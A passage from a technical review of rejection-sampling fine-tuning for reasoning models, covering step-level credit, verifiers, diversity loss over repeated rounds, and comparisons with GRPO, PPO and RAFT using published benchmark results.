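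The objection is justified when there are few samples. If only one failed response to this prompt is sampled, there is a 40 percent chance that it opens with division, and penalising it then makes the better opening less likely. Long solutions make this worse, because more sound steps are penalised along with the error.

Setlur and colleagues dealt with this by looking for the step that went wrong. They sampled eight wrong responses per problem. From the end of each step, they sampled further completions to estimate the chance of reaching the correct answer within five attempts. They cut each response off after the first step where this chance was lowest, and used the shortened text as the rejected response in a DPO pair.

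The advantage of a step is how much it changes the chance of success. In the pens example, opening with division raises a single attempt's chance from 0.25 to 0.40, an advantage of +0.15. A fatal mistake in the second step lowers it from 0.40 to 0, an advantage of −0.40. The estimate is therefore positive for the first step and negative for the second, although the verifier marked the whole response wrong. Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on suitably chosen pairs of steps has the same optimum as advantage-weighted regression applied to each step.

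They found that RFT on the model's own correct solutions matched ordinary fine-tuning on about twice as many synthetic problems. Adding the step-level pairs raised this to about eight times as many. The eightfold figure leaves out the computation for the extra completions, so it measures the saving in problems and teacher-written solutions, not the total saving. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and it is unclear how large the multiplier would be for current ones.

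The same sampling can find bad steps in correct responses. Setlur and colleagues inserted misleading steps into solutions that still reached the correct answer. RFT on these solutions made the model worse than before, and step-level training afterwards raised its accuracy by more than 6 points. In their main experiment on MATH, adding low-value steps from correct responses to the rejected examples also improved accuracy at every dataset size.

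However, step-level training depends on good estimates. If most completions repeat a pointless step and still reach the answer, that step gets a high estimate and training reinforces it. In a small path-finding task, the method failed when it started from a model that had memorised the training set, because the memorised steps all appeared to work.

Li and Ng check the steps directly instead of sampling completions. For questions that come with written evidence, they ask a language model whether the evidence supports, contradicts or has no bearing on each sentence of the reasoning. If the evidence supports a sentence in a response with a negative advantage, their method reverses the sign of the advantage for that sentence, so training makes it more likely. Similarly, it makes a contradicted sentence less likely in a response with a positive advantage. They report fewer false statements and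 better reasoning with Qwen2.5 and Llama models. The method checks only whether a sentence is true, and a true sentence can still be useless for answering the question.

### Do convincing mistakes teach more?

Some failures are trivial, such as a missing final answer, while others contain a subtle error in an otherwise orderly solution. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether the second kind makes better training data. They used GRPO to train a separate model to produce wrong answers that look right. The reward was highest for properly formatted responses that had an incorrect final answer but whose reasoning both a reward model and a language-model judge rated highly. They then built DPO pairs with these responses as the rejected halves and the target model's own correct responses as the preferred halves.

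The target models had already gone through reinforcement learning. The next table gives their mean scores across seven benchmarks. These means are recalculated from the individual results because the published averages divide the sum of seven scores by eight.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
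| Then DPO with ordinary wrong answers | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| Then DPO with convincing wrong answers | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

All three models scored higher with convincing mistakes than with ordinary ones, which made every model worse. But convincing mistakes improved scores by only 0.3 to 0.6 points over reinforcement learning alone. The abstract claims an average improvement of 2.03 percent, which these scores do not support. For the 7B model, most of the gain came from ARC, a set of school science questions, and from AIME 2024, while three of the seven scores fell.

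Di and colleagues also removed the requirement that the separate model's answers be wrong, so some rejected responses were correct. Training the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on these pairs lowered its average on the five mathematics benchmarks from 33.3 to 27.0. A verifier that rejects correct answers could do similar harm in any method that penalises failures, whereas in RFT the same mistake only discards a usable sample.

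### Training a verifier on the failures

Developers can also use the wrong answers to train a second model, a verifier, that ranks answers. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds of a loop close to RFT, with 16 samples per problem in each round. They trained the generator only on correct solutions and used DPO to train the verifier on pairs of correct and wrong solutions. They scored each solution by the probability the verifier assigned to it. For new problems, they used best-of-n sampling, in which the generator writes several solutions and the verifier picks the one it scores highest.

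V-STaR improved accuracy over earlier methods by 6 to 17 percentage points on mathematics and 4 to 12 on programming, using Llama 2 and Code Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Some of those methods gave a single answer, while V-STaR chose the best of 64, so part of the gain came from extra computation when answering. V-STaR also beat verifiers that chose from 64 answers but were trained on answers from a generator that never improved. Collecting wrong answers over three rounds worked better than collecting the same number in one, because the generator improves between rounds and its mistakes become harder to spot.

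Hosseini and colleagues also tried using the verifier to write answers. Within 2,000 updates it ranked answers much better, but its own pass@1 had begun to fall. This fits the DPO loss, which rewards a larger gap between correct and wrong answers even if both become less likely. A larger gap is enough to improve ranking, but the model generates correct answers less often if their probability falls.

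They then used the verifier in the training loop to choose the 8 highest-scoring correct solutions from 64 samples, and trained the generator on those. This brought no substantial gain on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The verifier was most useful for ranking the final candidates.

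## What happens to the variety of answers over repeated rounds?

Repeated rounds of RFT often make a model's answers less varied. The sampling and training cause this narrowing, not the correctness filter by itself. In the pens example, exact conditioning on success divides the probability of every correct response by the same pass rate, so response A remains four times as probable as response B. Another exact round would change nothing, because every response now passes.

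Stopping training early, for example, changes the ratio of A's probability to B's. In the three-score model, the first gradient step raises each correct response's score, on average, by its probability times the failure rate. A step of size 1 therefore adds 0.15 to A's score and 0.04 to B's, and the ratio rises from 4 to about 4.5. Training to convergence on the same data would return the ratio to 4, but a developer who stops early and samples again starts the next round from the higher ratio.

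### Drift from small samples

Small samples reduce variety even when training is exact. Suppose a prompt has two correct methods, each accounting for half of the model's correct responses. In every round, the filter keeps $K$ responses and the developer refits the model to them exactly. If one method has share $x$ before a round, its share $x'$ afterwards has mean $x$ and variance $x(1-x)/K$.

Let $D = 2x(1-x)$ be the chance that two correct responses drawn from the model use different methods. Its average after the round is

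$$\mathbb{E}[D'] = 2\Big(x - x^2 - \frac{x(1-x)}{K}\Big) = \Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)D.$$

With $K = 4$, this chance shrinks by a quarter each round, from 50 percent at the start to an average of 12 percent after five rounds. By then there is a 72 percent chance that one of the methods has vanished, even though neither has an advantage. Geneticists use the same calculation for the random loss of gene variants in small populations. Larger samples slow the loss. With $K = 32$, the chance still averages 43 percent after five rounds.

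The illustration assumes that the model learns each prompt separately, that both methods stay equally reliable, and that each round trains only on the newest responses. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so thousands of prompts together determine its general preference for a method such as dividing first. If 7,500 prompts supply four responses each, chance alone barely changes that preference. Drift therefore explains the loss of a method specific to one problem better than it explains a general fall in variety.

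### Sampling settings and repeated passes

Sampling at a temperature below 1 systematically reduces the variety of answers, even with unlimited samples. Suppose a single token decides between two equally reliable methods, and the odds are 4 to 1. At a temperature of 0.7, the odds in the training data are 4 to the power 1/0.7, or about 7 to 1. If the model fits that data exactly each round and the developer keeps sampling at 0.7, the odds reach about 3,800 to 1 after five rounds.

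*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) measured the effect of such settings without a correctness filter. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 factual questions once each and was then trained on all its answers. Training on exact samples from the current model has an expected gradient of zero, for the same reason that a baseline does not change the average policy gradient, so the model should not have become more predictable. But its entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell by 60 percent between the first set of answers and the fifth.

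Two settings caused most of the loss in entropy. The model trained on each answer twice, and the sampler used a top-p of 0.95, so it drew only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95 percent of the probability. At 73 percent of the steps in the first round, a single token reached that threshold, so the sampler could only pick that token. Under the standard settings, 79.5 percent of the entropy remained after each round. Switching off top-p raised this to 85.6 percent, and training on each answer only once raised it to 94.4 percent. With both changes the entropy stayed flat, although only one run tested that combination.

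### Measurements with a correctness filter

Zeng and colleagues ran nine rounds of RFT on MATH with Mistral-7B, drawing 32 samples per problem at a temperature of 1. They measured variety as the share of distinct equations among correct responses. When they filtered responses only by final answer, this share fell sharply over the rounds. The table gives their final scores on the MATH test set, in percent. The last column shows how many problems had at least four different correct responses among 32 samples.

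| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Four or more correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human solutions | 17.0 | 60.8 | 31.2 |
| ReST-EM | 22.8 | 60.0 | 33.6 |
| Iterative RFT | 24.2 | 63.4 | 38.2 |
| Online RFT (nine short rounds) | 23.0 | 57.2 | 38.2 |
| Online RFT with a reward model | 23.2 | 62.6 | 39.2 |
| B-STaR | 27.8 | 67.2 | 42.2 |

Compared with SFT, online RFT increased the number of problems the model solved several times but reduced the number it solved at least once. This reduction did not occur on every benchmark. Pass@32, the percentage of problems with at least one correct response in 32 attempts, was almost unchanged on GSM8K (88.5 and 88.1) and rose from 43.5 to 45.8 on the programming problems in APPS. On MATH, adding a reward model that scores individual steps kept variety from declining. Zeng and colleagues suggest that filtering on the answer alone favours similar reasoning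 paths, while scoring the steps selects good paths of different kinds.

*Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) reports that a single model's responses on MATH became significantly less varied as it was repeatedly fine-tuned on generated responses. The model stopped improving after one round and then got worse. Entropy also fell in the RAFT runs of Xiong and colleagues.

However, in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) found that variety increased. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K problems, sampling eight responses to each and keeping only the shortest correct one. Entropy and the number of distinct final answers rose in all three runs, while GRPO lowered both. The team sampled at a temperature of 1 with no top-p limit, which removes one known cause of narrowing.

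Much of the added variety consisted of wrong answers, because a GSM8K problem has only one correct final answer. Pass@1 ended 0.8 to 1.9 points below the starting model. Among correct responses, 51 percent of three-word sequences were unique after RFT and 44 percent after GRPO. RFT therefore kept more variety than GRPO did, but this comparison doesn't show that it added any to the original model's correct solutions.

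### Fewer methods or fewer solvable problems?

A model can stop using some methods and still solve the same problems. If the pens model stopped using response B and gave response A with probability 0.25, its pass rate would be unchanged, and so would pass@k for every $k$. As Rath and colleagues point out, pass@k depends only on the pass rate, so it cannot detect this loss of variety.

The set of solvable problems can also shrink while average accuracy rises. Suppose training raises one problem's pass rate from 50 to 90 percent and lowers another's from 2 percent to 0. Average pass@1 rises from 26 to 45 percent, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7 to 50 percent.

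In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards beat their base models with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 samples per problem (pass@128). In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 declined. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's did not close the gap, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss.

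They concluded that this training makes existing solutions easier to sample and does not teach new ones. Their main evidence is that the trained models solved almost no problems that the base models did not. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, but they tested this on only two problems. Unlike RFT, the algorithms they tested directly lower the probability of wrong answers, so the results apply to RFT only by analogy. The closest evidence on RFT is the fall in pass@32 on MATH and Zhu and colleagues' finding that training only on correct responses lowered pass@256.

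Several researchers have replied that pass@k at large $k$ may not measure reasoning. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues argue in *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) that when answers are numbers, the metric rewards guessing more as $k$ grows. A model that guesses correctly once in a thousand attempts has a pass@1024 of 64 percent. Their alternative, Cover@τ, counts a problem as solved only if at least a fraction τ of the responses are correct, and it changes the ranking of some training methods.

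Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a response only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct. By this measure, a trained 32B model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 with up to 1,024 samples. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva and less clear gains on easier benchmarks. An 8B language model judged the reasoning, so the judge's errors affect the result. Yue and colleagues had checked some reasoning by hand and found that, of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems the base model solved, 24 had at least one response with sound reasoning, so guessing doesn't explain the base model's success there.

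Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the decline in pass@256 but dispute what it means. They followed individual problems through the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more problems stopped being solvable, so a net decline can hide real gains. Most of the gains came early. Between the fifth and twentieth pass over the data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6.

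*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) offers an explanation for such gains that also fits RFT. Every step has to be right, so a modest improvement in each step can make a long correct solution far more likely. If each step of the ten-step proof described earlier is right half of the time, the pass rate is 0.001, and 256 samples contain a correct response only 22 percent of the time. If practice on easier problems raises the chance of getting each step right to 0.8, the pass rate becomes 0.11 and 256 samples almost always contain a correct response. The model can then solve more problems in practice, though whether this counts as a new ability or a more reliable old one is partly a matter of definition.

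### Which remedies help?

The table compares some common remedies in the drift illustration. It shows the average chance that two correct responses use different methods, as a percentage of its starting value.

| Training data in each round | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 new responses | 75 | 24 | 6 |
| 32 new responses | 97 | 85 | 73 |
| 4 new responses, one kept per method | 88 | 51 | 26 |
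| 4 new responses plus all earlier ones | 75 | 67 | 65 |

Removing duplicates restores an even split whenever both methods appear in the sample, but it cannot restore a method that is missing from all four responses. Starting from an even split, one of the methods is missing 12.5 percent of the time. Removing duplicates also requires a test for whether two responses use the same method. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) notes that independent samples are often superficial variations on one strategy, so a filter that compares wording or equations may keep several copies of the same idea. The paper addresses this by prompting the model for different strategies before filtering. Models trained on those samples consistently outperformed models trained on independent ones.

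In the table, keeping earlier data helps most because each new round makes up a smaller share of the total. The average stays above 63 percent of its starting value no matter how many rounds follow. Polu and colleagues accumulated proofs this way. But old responses also keep the model close to an earlier, weaker policy. Human-written answers can also counteract narrowing, but they can overcorrect. When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of each round's answers with reference answers, entropy rose by about 31 percent per round, and the model ended up less confident than its accuracy justified.

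Sampling at a higher temperature can preserve rare solution methods if the model can still produce them. B-STaR, Zeng and colleagues' method, raises the temperature as training proceeds and also adjusts the reward model's threshold. Online RFT with the same reward model scored 46.8 percent on GSM8K and 23.2 percent on MATH. Adjusting only the temperature raised these scores to 53.1 and 25.0 percent.

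Retraining from the base model discards earlier parameter changes, but the training data can still carry the narrowing forward. In the drift illustration, the starting parameters make no difference because the model fits the kept responses exactly. *Break Step* (2026) fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model in each generation on text from the previous one, and the models still lost lexical variety, at different speeds. These loops used a quality filter instead of a correctness check and repeated the same random seed for sampling, so they may exaggerate the loss in ordinary RFT. Restarting also does not reliably preserve coverage. In the comparison by Zeng and colleagues, ReST-EM, which restarts every round, had a lower pass@32 than iterative RFT, which continues from the latest model, on MATH (60.0 vs. 63.4) but a higher one on GSM8K (89.9 vs. 88.9).

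Fresh prompts reduce how often a model trains on the same solutions, but new wording alone is not enough if the problems need the same solution. *R-Diverse* (2026) studies self-play, in which a model also writes the training problems. With an existing method, R-Zero, Qwen3-4B's average mathematics score fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth. Penalising problems that repeated earlier ones or tested the same skills let the score keep rising, to 52.6.

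Developers can also drop prompts that the model already solves. Chen and colleagues excluded those with at least six correct responses out of eight. Compared with training on all prompts, this raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 73.7 to 77.2 percent but lowered pass@1 from 38.5 to 37.9. On Minerva, pass@256 rose from 77.9 to 80.8, but pass@1 fell from 38.9 to 35.0. Stopping after five passes instead of twenty had a similar effect. Both options are easy to apply to RFT, although these runs also trained on wrong responses.

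### What does a verifier prevent?

"Model collapse" is the decline that can follow when models train repeatedly on generated text. Rare content disappears first, and eventually performance falls. Without a check, each generation also learns from the previous one's mistakes. A reliable verifier filters out those mistakes and adds information that the model's own text does not contain, such as the known answer to a problem, so RFT can raise the pass rate when training on unfiltered output cannot.

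The verifier does not preserve variety, because a hundred copies of one correct solution pass as easily as a hundred different ones. It also does not preserve abilities that the training prompts never test.

An imperfect verifier also limits the gains. According to a summary by Sumit and colleagues, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi and colleagues, 2025) found that verification brings early improvement that levels off or reverses unless the verifier is perfectly reliable. A variation on the pens example shows why improvement can level off. Suppose the model gives correct responses with a total probability of 0.25 and, with probability 0.05, one flawed response that the verifier always accepts. An exact round raises that flawed response's share from 5 to 17 percent. Every response then passes the verifier, so further rounds cannot reduce that share.

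The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for an external check. In a single run, Sumit and colleagues kept the more confident half of each round's answers. Entropy fell to 83 percent of its previous value each round, compared with 88 percent when they kept a random half, and the model became more overconfident. Selecting by confidence favours the model's most predictable answers, whether or not they are correct.

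## How does it compare with reinforcement learning in experiments, and how are the two combined?

Published comparisons of RFT with full reinforcement learning have had mixed results. RFT scored higher in some, within a point in others, and more than ten points lower in one. It tends to do better when developers keep sampling from the updated model than when they sample once and train on the result. Some developers combine the two methods, for example by training a model with reinforcement learning and then training another model on its filtered outputs.

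### An early result in favour of filtering

*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared expert iteration with PPO on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each round of expert iteration drew 96 responses per training problem, removed wrong and duplicate ones, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the rest. PPO drew four responses per problem and kept updating the same model. The table gives GSM8K results, in percent, for runs that began with fine-tuning on human solutions.

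| Training | 7B, one greedy response | 13B, one greedy response | 7B, pass@96 | 13B, pass@96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 41 | 48 | 72 | 84 |
| Expert iteration, two rounds | 48 | 53 | 80 | 88 |
| PPO | 44 | 51 | 77 | 85 |

Without human solutions, PPO scored one point higher than expert iteration on GSM8K. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, expert iteration scored 14 points higher than PPO with the smaller model and 18 points higher with the larger one.

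Expert iteration used about ten times as many samples as PPO in the runs shown in the table, but both took about a day because PPO needs more memory and so generates responses more slowly. In the runs without human solutions, Havrilla and colleagues also tried expert iteration with 4 samples per problem instead of 96. With 4, it needed about as many samples as PPO on GSM8K, and its final score was only a few points lower than with 96.

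They give two reasons why the simpler method did about as well as PPO. First, PPO has more of an advantage when the environment responds randomly, and in text generation the environment is deterministic. Second, neither method explored much beyond what the pretrained model could already do, so PPO had little chance to benefit from its more elaborate updates. They also note that PPO had beaten filtering in earlier work where the reward came from a learned model of human preferences. Unlike plain filtering, PPO penalises large departures from the starting model, which limits how far training can exploit errors in such a reward.

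The study did not include GRPO, which has since become a common choice for training on checkable answers. PPO did worse than GRPO in the next comparison, so beating PPO is a weaker result than it may seem.

### RAFT and GRPO with fresh samples

Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on Numina-Math, a set of about 860,000 math problems. In each iteration, the current model answered 1,024 problems four times each. RAFT trained on the correct responses, and RAFT++ added the importance ratios and clipping described earlier. Xiong and colleagues tuned the settings of every method and scored each model by its average accuracy over 16 sampled responses to each test problem. The table gives these scores, in percent, averaged over three benchmarks (MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench).

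| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | Not tested |
| REINFORCE, rewards of +1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT achieved 88 percent of GRPO's improvement with the Qwen model and 84 percent with the LLaMA model. RAFT++ also ignores wrong responses, but it came within a point of GRPO on both models. A difference of 0.2 points is too small to rank the two methods.

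RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed around iteration 100 and GRPO later overtook it. By then, the entropy of the RAFT++ model had fallen much faster than that of the GRPO model. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to this loss of variety, since a model that keeps writing similar responses rarely finds a new correct approach.

They tested this explanation on the LLaMA model by raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. The limit mainly affects rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 stops contributing to the gradient once its probability passes 0.012, while one at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. With the higher limit, entropy was more stable and RAFT++ did better late in training. This supports the explanation, although a higher limit also allows larger updates.

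Further experiments with the LLaMA model tested why GRPO beats plain REINFORCE. When all four responses to a prompt are wrong, REINFORCE with a reward of −1 lowers the probability of all four and has no correct response to raise. Dropping these prompts improved the training reward considerably. Dropping prompts with only correct responses had little effect, as did dividing the rewards by their standard deviation. GRPO automatically ignores both kinds of prompt, because the advantages are all zero when every response gets the same reward.

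Updates from all-wrong groups are harmful even though they point in a useful direction on average. For a prompt with pass rate $p$, the average REINFORCE update with rewards of +1 and −1 is $2\nabla p$. Four sampled responses are all wrong with probability $(1-p)^4$, and the average update from such a group is $\nabla p/(1-p)$, so these groups contribute $(1-p)^3\,\nabla p$ to the average update. At a pass rate of 0.05, this is 43 percent of it. The harm therefore probably comes from noise or from taking more than one step on the same samples. RFT avoids it by dropping prompts with no correct response.

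### A controlled comparison with samples drawn once

Chaudhry tested whether RFT could match GRPO when given the same prompts and verifier. The test used computer-generated counting problems. One example takes the integers from 3 to 51, keeps those divisible by 8, squares them, reverses the digits of each result and asks for the median, which is 652. Each problem has one integer answer, so a program can check every response.

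The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Base. Both methods used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Chaudhry compared them on three sets of prompts:

- The easy set had 100 problems that the starting model solved at least six times out of eight.
- The mixed set had 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard problems.
- The curated set had the 73 problems from the mixed set that the starting model solved between one and seven times out of eight.

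For RFT, the starting model answered each problem 192 times, and training used every distinct correct response. For each prompt set, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes over the data, and chose the one that did best on separate validation problems. GRPO used a single recipe, adapted from an earlier study without further tuning. It made 300 updates, each with eight new responses to each of eight prompts, or 19,200 responses in total. RFT drew the same number for the easy and mixed sets.

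Chaudhry recorded the hypotheses, predictions and criteria for success before training began. The plan was to compare GRPO with RFT only on the curated prompts. After seeing the test results, Chaudhry added the comparisons on the other two prompt sets and a three-round version of RFT.

The table shows the percentage of 300 new problems answered correctly, averaged over three training runs. The greedy columns use one response per problem, and the sampled columns average over eight responses drawn at a temperature of 1. The starting model scored 67.3 with greedy decoding and 42.5 with sampling.

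| Training prompts | RFT, greedy | GRPO, greedy | RFT, sampled | GRPO, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 53.5 | 70.1 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 77.1 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 51.2 | 76.3 |
| Curated, three rounds of RFT | 70.1 | | 58.5 | |

With greedy decoding, GRPO beat one round of RFT by 8.4 points when both trained on the easy set, 9.2 on the mixed set and 10.9 on the curated set. One round of RFT hardly changed the starting model's greedy accuracy, so these gaps are about as large as GRPO's total improvement. When GRPO trained on the mixed or curated set, most of its improvement came from hard problems. On the 100 hard test problems, the starting model scored 29.0 percent, the one-round RFT models between 23.3 and 29.7, and the GRPO models between 40.7 and 58.0.

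RFT improved sampled accuracy, but perhaps only by teaching the model to finish its answers properly. In a control run, the model was trained using GRPO with a reward for any response that stated a final answer, right or wrong. Sampled accuracy rose to 60.3 percent, higher than with any version of RFT.

RFT scored 2.7 points lower on the curated prompts than on the mixed set. Chaudhry had predicted that curation would give RFT most of GRPO's advantage, since part of that advantage might come from ignoring prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong. Curation made little difference to GRPO because it already filters prompts as it trains. On the mixed set, the share of groups with identical rewards, which GRPO ignores, rose from 26–29 percent early in training to 61–70 percent at the end.

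Sampling again from the improved model helped more. Three rounds of RFT, with 64 samples per prompt in each round, closed about 30 percent of the gap on the curated set (3.2 of 10.9 points).

GRPO's lead over RFT looks robust on this task. GRPO scored at least ten points higher in all three pairs of runs on the curated set. Its responses were longer, so more of them reached the limit of 4,352 tokens and counted as wrong. Even if every unfinished RFT response had been correct and every unfinished GRPO response wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a separate test with larger ranges of numbers and more steps, between 20 and 55 percent of GRPO's responses reached the limit, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from that test.

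The smaller effects are less certain. Scoring the same model on a different machine changed accuracy by up to 2.3 points, which is close to the effect of curation and to the gain from repeated rounds. All three one-round RFT runs used the same set of samples, so the spread between them understates the uncertainty. The experiment covers one artificial task and one small model, and full fine-tuning might give different results.

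### Why do the results differ?

RFT came close to GRPO in the experiment by Xiong and colleagues but fell far behind in the counting experiment. The choice of metric does not explain the difference, because Xiong and colleagues measured sampled accuracy, and by that measure GRPO's lead in the counting experiment was even larger, at 17 to 25 points.

A more likely explanation is how often RFT draws new samples. The next table lists comparisons from this section and earlier ones. A negative number means RFT or expert iteration did better.

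| Comparison | When RFT drew new samples | Lead of reinforcement learning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Havrilla and colleagues, PPO, GSM8K | In each of two rounds | −4 and −2 |
| Xiong and colleagues, GRPO against RAFT | Every iteration | 4.0 and 2.5 |
| Xiong and colleagues, GRPO against RAFT++ | Every iteration | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Samineni and colleagues, GRPO, GSM8K | Throughout training | 2.6 to 4.7 |
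| *NFT*, GRPO, 7B model | Throughout training | 1.2 |
| *NFT*, DAPO, 7B and 32B models | Throughout training | 2.9 and 7.1 |
| Chaudhry, GRPO, curated prompts | In each of three rounds | 7.7 |
| Chaudhry, GRPO | Once | 8.4 to 10.9 |

The largest gaps occur when RFT samples only once, but there are exceptions. Expert iteration with only two rounds of sampling beat PPO, and RFT trailed DAPO by 7.1 points with a 32B model even though it used fresh samples. The studies also used different models, tasks and algorithms, so the table cannot isolate the effect of sampling.

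The number of prompts may also matter. Xiong and colleagues had 860,000 prompts and used 1,024 per iteration, so they would have needed about 840 iterations to use every prompt once, whereas Chaudhry had at most 100 prompts. On the mixed set, RFT trained four times on each of about 80 correct responses per prompt, all generated by the starting model. GRPO returned to each prompt about 24 times and sampled new responses each time.

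Easy prompts also dominated the RFT data in the counting experiment. In the mixed set, RFT kept about 18 responses per hard prompt, compared with 112 for each of the others. GRPO draws eight responses whenever it visits a prompt and gives rare successes more weight. Chaudhry suggests that capping the number of responses kept per prompt might narrow the gap, though nobody tested this in the experiment. The suggestion fits the MaxRL results, which favour stronger weights on hard prompts.

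RAFT had no such cap either. With only four samples, a prompt can supply at most four correct responses per visit, but the imbalance between easy and hard prompts is on average the same as with 192. Fresh sampling reduces this imbalance only as the model improves. If a hard prompt's pass rate rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and an easy prompt's rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the easy prompt goes from supplying 9 times as many correct responses as the hard one to about 2.4 times as many.

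The counting experiment doesn't separate the effects of several other differences between GRPO and RFT. GRPO learned from wrong responses, compared responses within a group and drew new samples 300 times instead of three. On the curated set, its learning rate was five times RFT's, and it used 19,200 responses to RFT's 14,016. The extra responses probably matter least, because GRPO led by almost as much on the two sets where both methods used the same number.

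Three rounds of RFT also kept more correct responses and took more training steps, so the gain does not come only from fresher samples. A clearer test would run RFT on the same 100 prompts with new samples at every step, both with and without a cap. The remaining gap to GRPO would then be a better measure of the value of wrong responses. In Zhu and colleagues' runs, training on correct responses alone finished about two points behind GRPO on MATH with one sample per problem, which suggests that the gap could be small.

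### Filtering before reinforcement learning

Meta combined the two methods in its Llama 2-Chat models, released in 2023. It trained several versions on human feedback. For the early versions, it used only best-of-n selection, in which a reward model picks the best of several responses and the model is fine-tuned on them. For later versions, it also applied PPO to the fine-tuned model. Best-of-n selection explores widely because the model writes many responses to each prompt before training. PPO draws fewer responses per prompt, but each new batch comes from an updated model.

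Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated responses for the filtering stage. Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the selected responses. This gave them some of the large model's ability without the need to generate and filter responses separately for each size.

One version trained only on the previous version's responses and became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier versions, which largely solved the problem.

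### Training a fresh model on the results of reinforcement learning

Some recent pipelines reverse this order. They use reinforcement learning to produce a strong model, then filter its responses and train another model on them. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* credits the approach to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in 2025, and describes these steps:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on a broad set of tasks, with a few tens of thousands of worked examples of reasoning.
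2. Train this model with GRPO, drawing 16 responses per prompt.
3. Sample four responses from the trained model to each question in a large pool, and keep about a million of them in total.
4. Return to the pretrained model and fine-tune it on the kept responses, together with ordinary questions and short answers.
5. Train two copies of the new model with GRPO, one on tasks with graded rewards and one on tasks with right-or-wrong answers, and merge their parameters into a single model.

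The filter in step 3 requires a reward above a threshold that depends on the task. A language model also judges the quality of the reasoning, and the selection favours questions on which the four responses agree.

The model's developers at Tencent give two reasons for this indirect approach. Using reinforcement learning to extend reasoning to a very large number of questions takes a lot of compute, whereas a model that has already learned to reason can answer them in a few attempts each. Reinforcement learning also narrows the range of the model's outputs, and further fine-tuning the same model would preserve that narrowness. As noted earlier, starting again from the pretrained model only partly avoids this.

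The main results compare the finished model with other models, so they don't show how much the filtering stage contributed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *EvolveSearch*. They trained a web-search agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by alternating between reinforcement learning (GRPO) and RFT, which reused responses the agent had written during reinforcement learning.

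Each cycle of GRPO used 8,000 new questions with 16 attempts at each, or 128,000 in total. For each question, Zhang and colleagues kept the correct attempt with the most searches, then selected 2,000 of these from the current and earlier cycles. They fine-tuned the original model on the selected attempts and started the next cycle of GRPO from the resulting model. The table compares this with continuing GRPO without the fine-tuning stage. It gives average accuracy in percent on four question sets similar to the training data and three others.

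| Cycle | GRPO only, similar questions | With RFT, similar questions | GRPO only, other questions | With RFT, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5 | 74.2 | 51.6 | 51.5 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 75.1 | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 53.2 | 53.7 |

By the third cycle, the combined method scored 2.4 points higher than GRPO alone on similar questions, partly because GRPO's score had fallen since the second cycle. The half-point lead on other questions is within sampling error, since those sets contain only 1,129 questions. The benefit is modest, but the fine-tuning data required no additional sampling.

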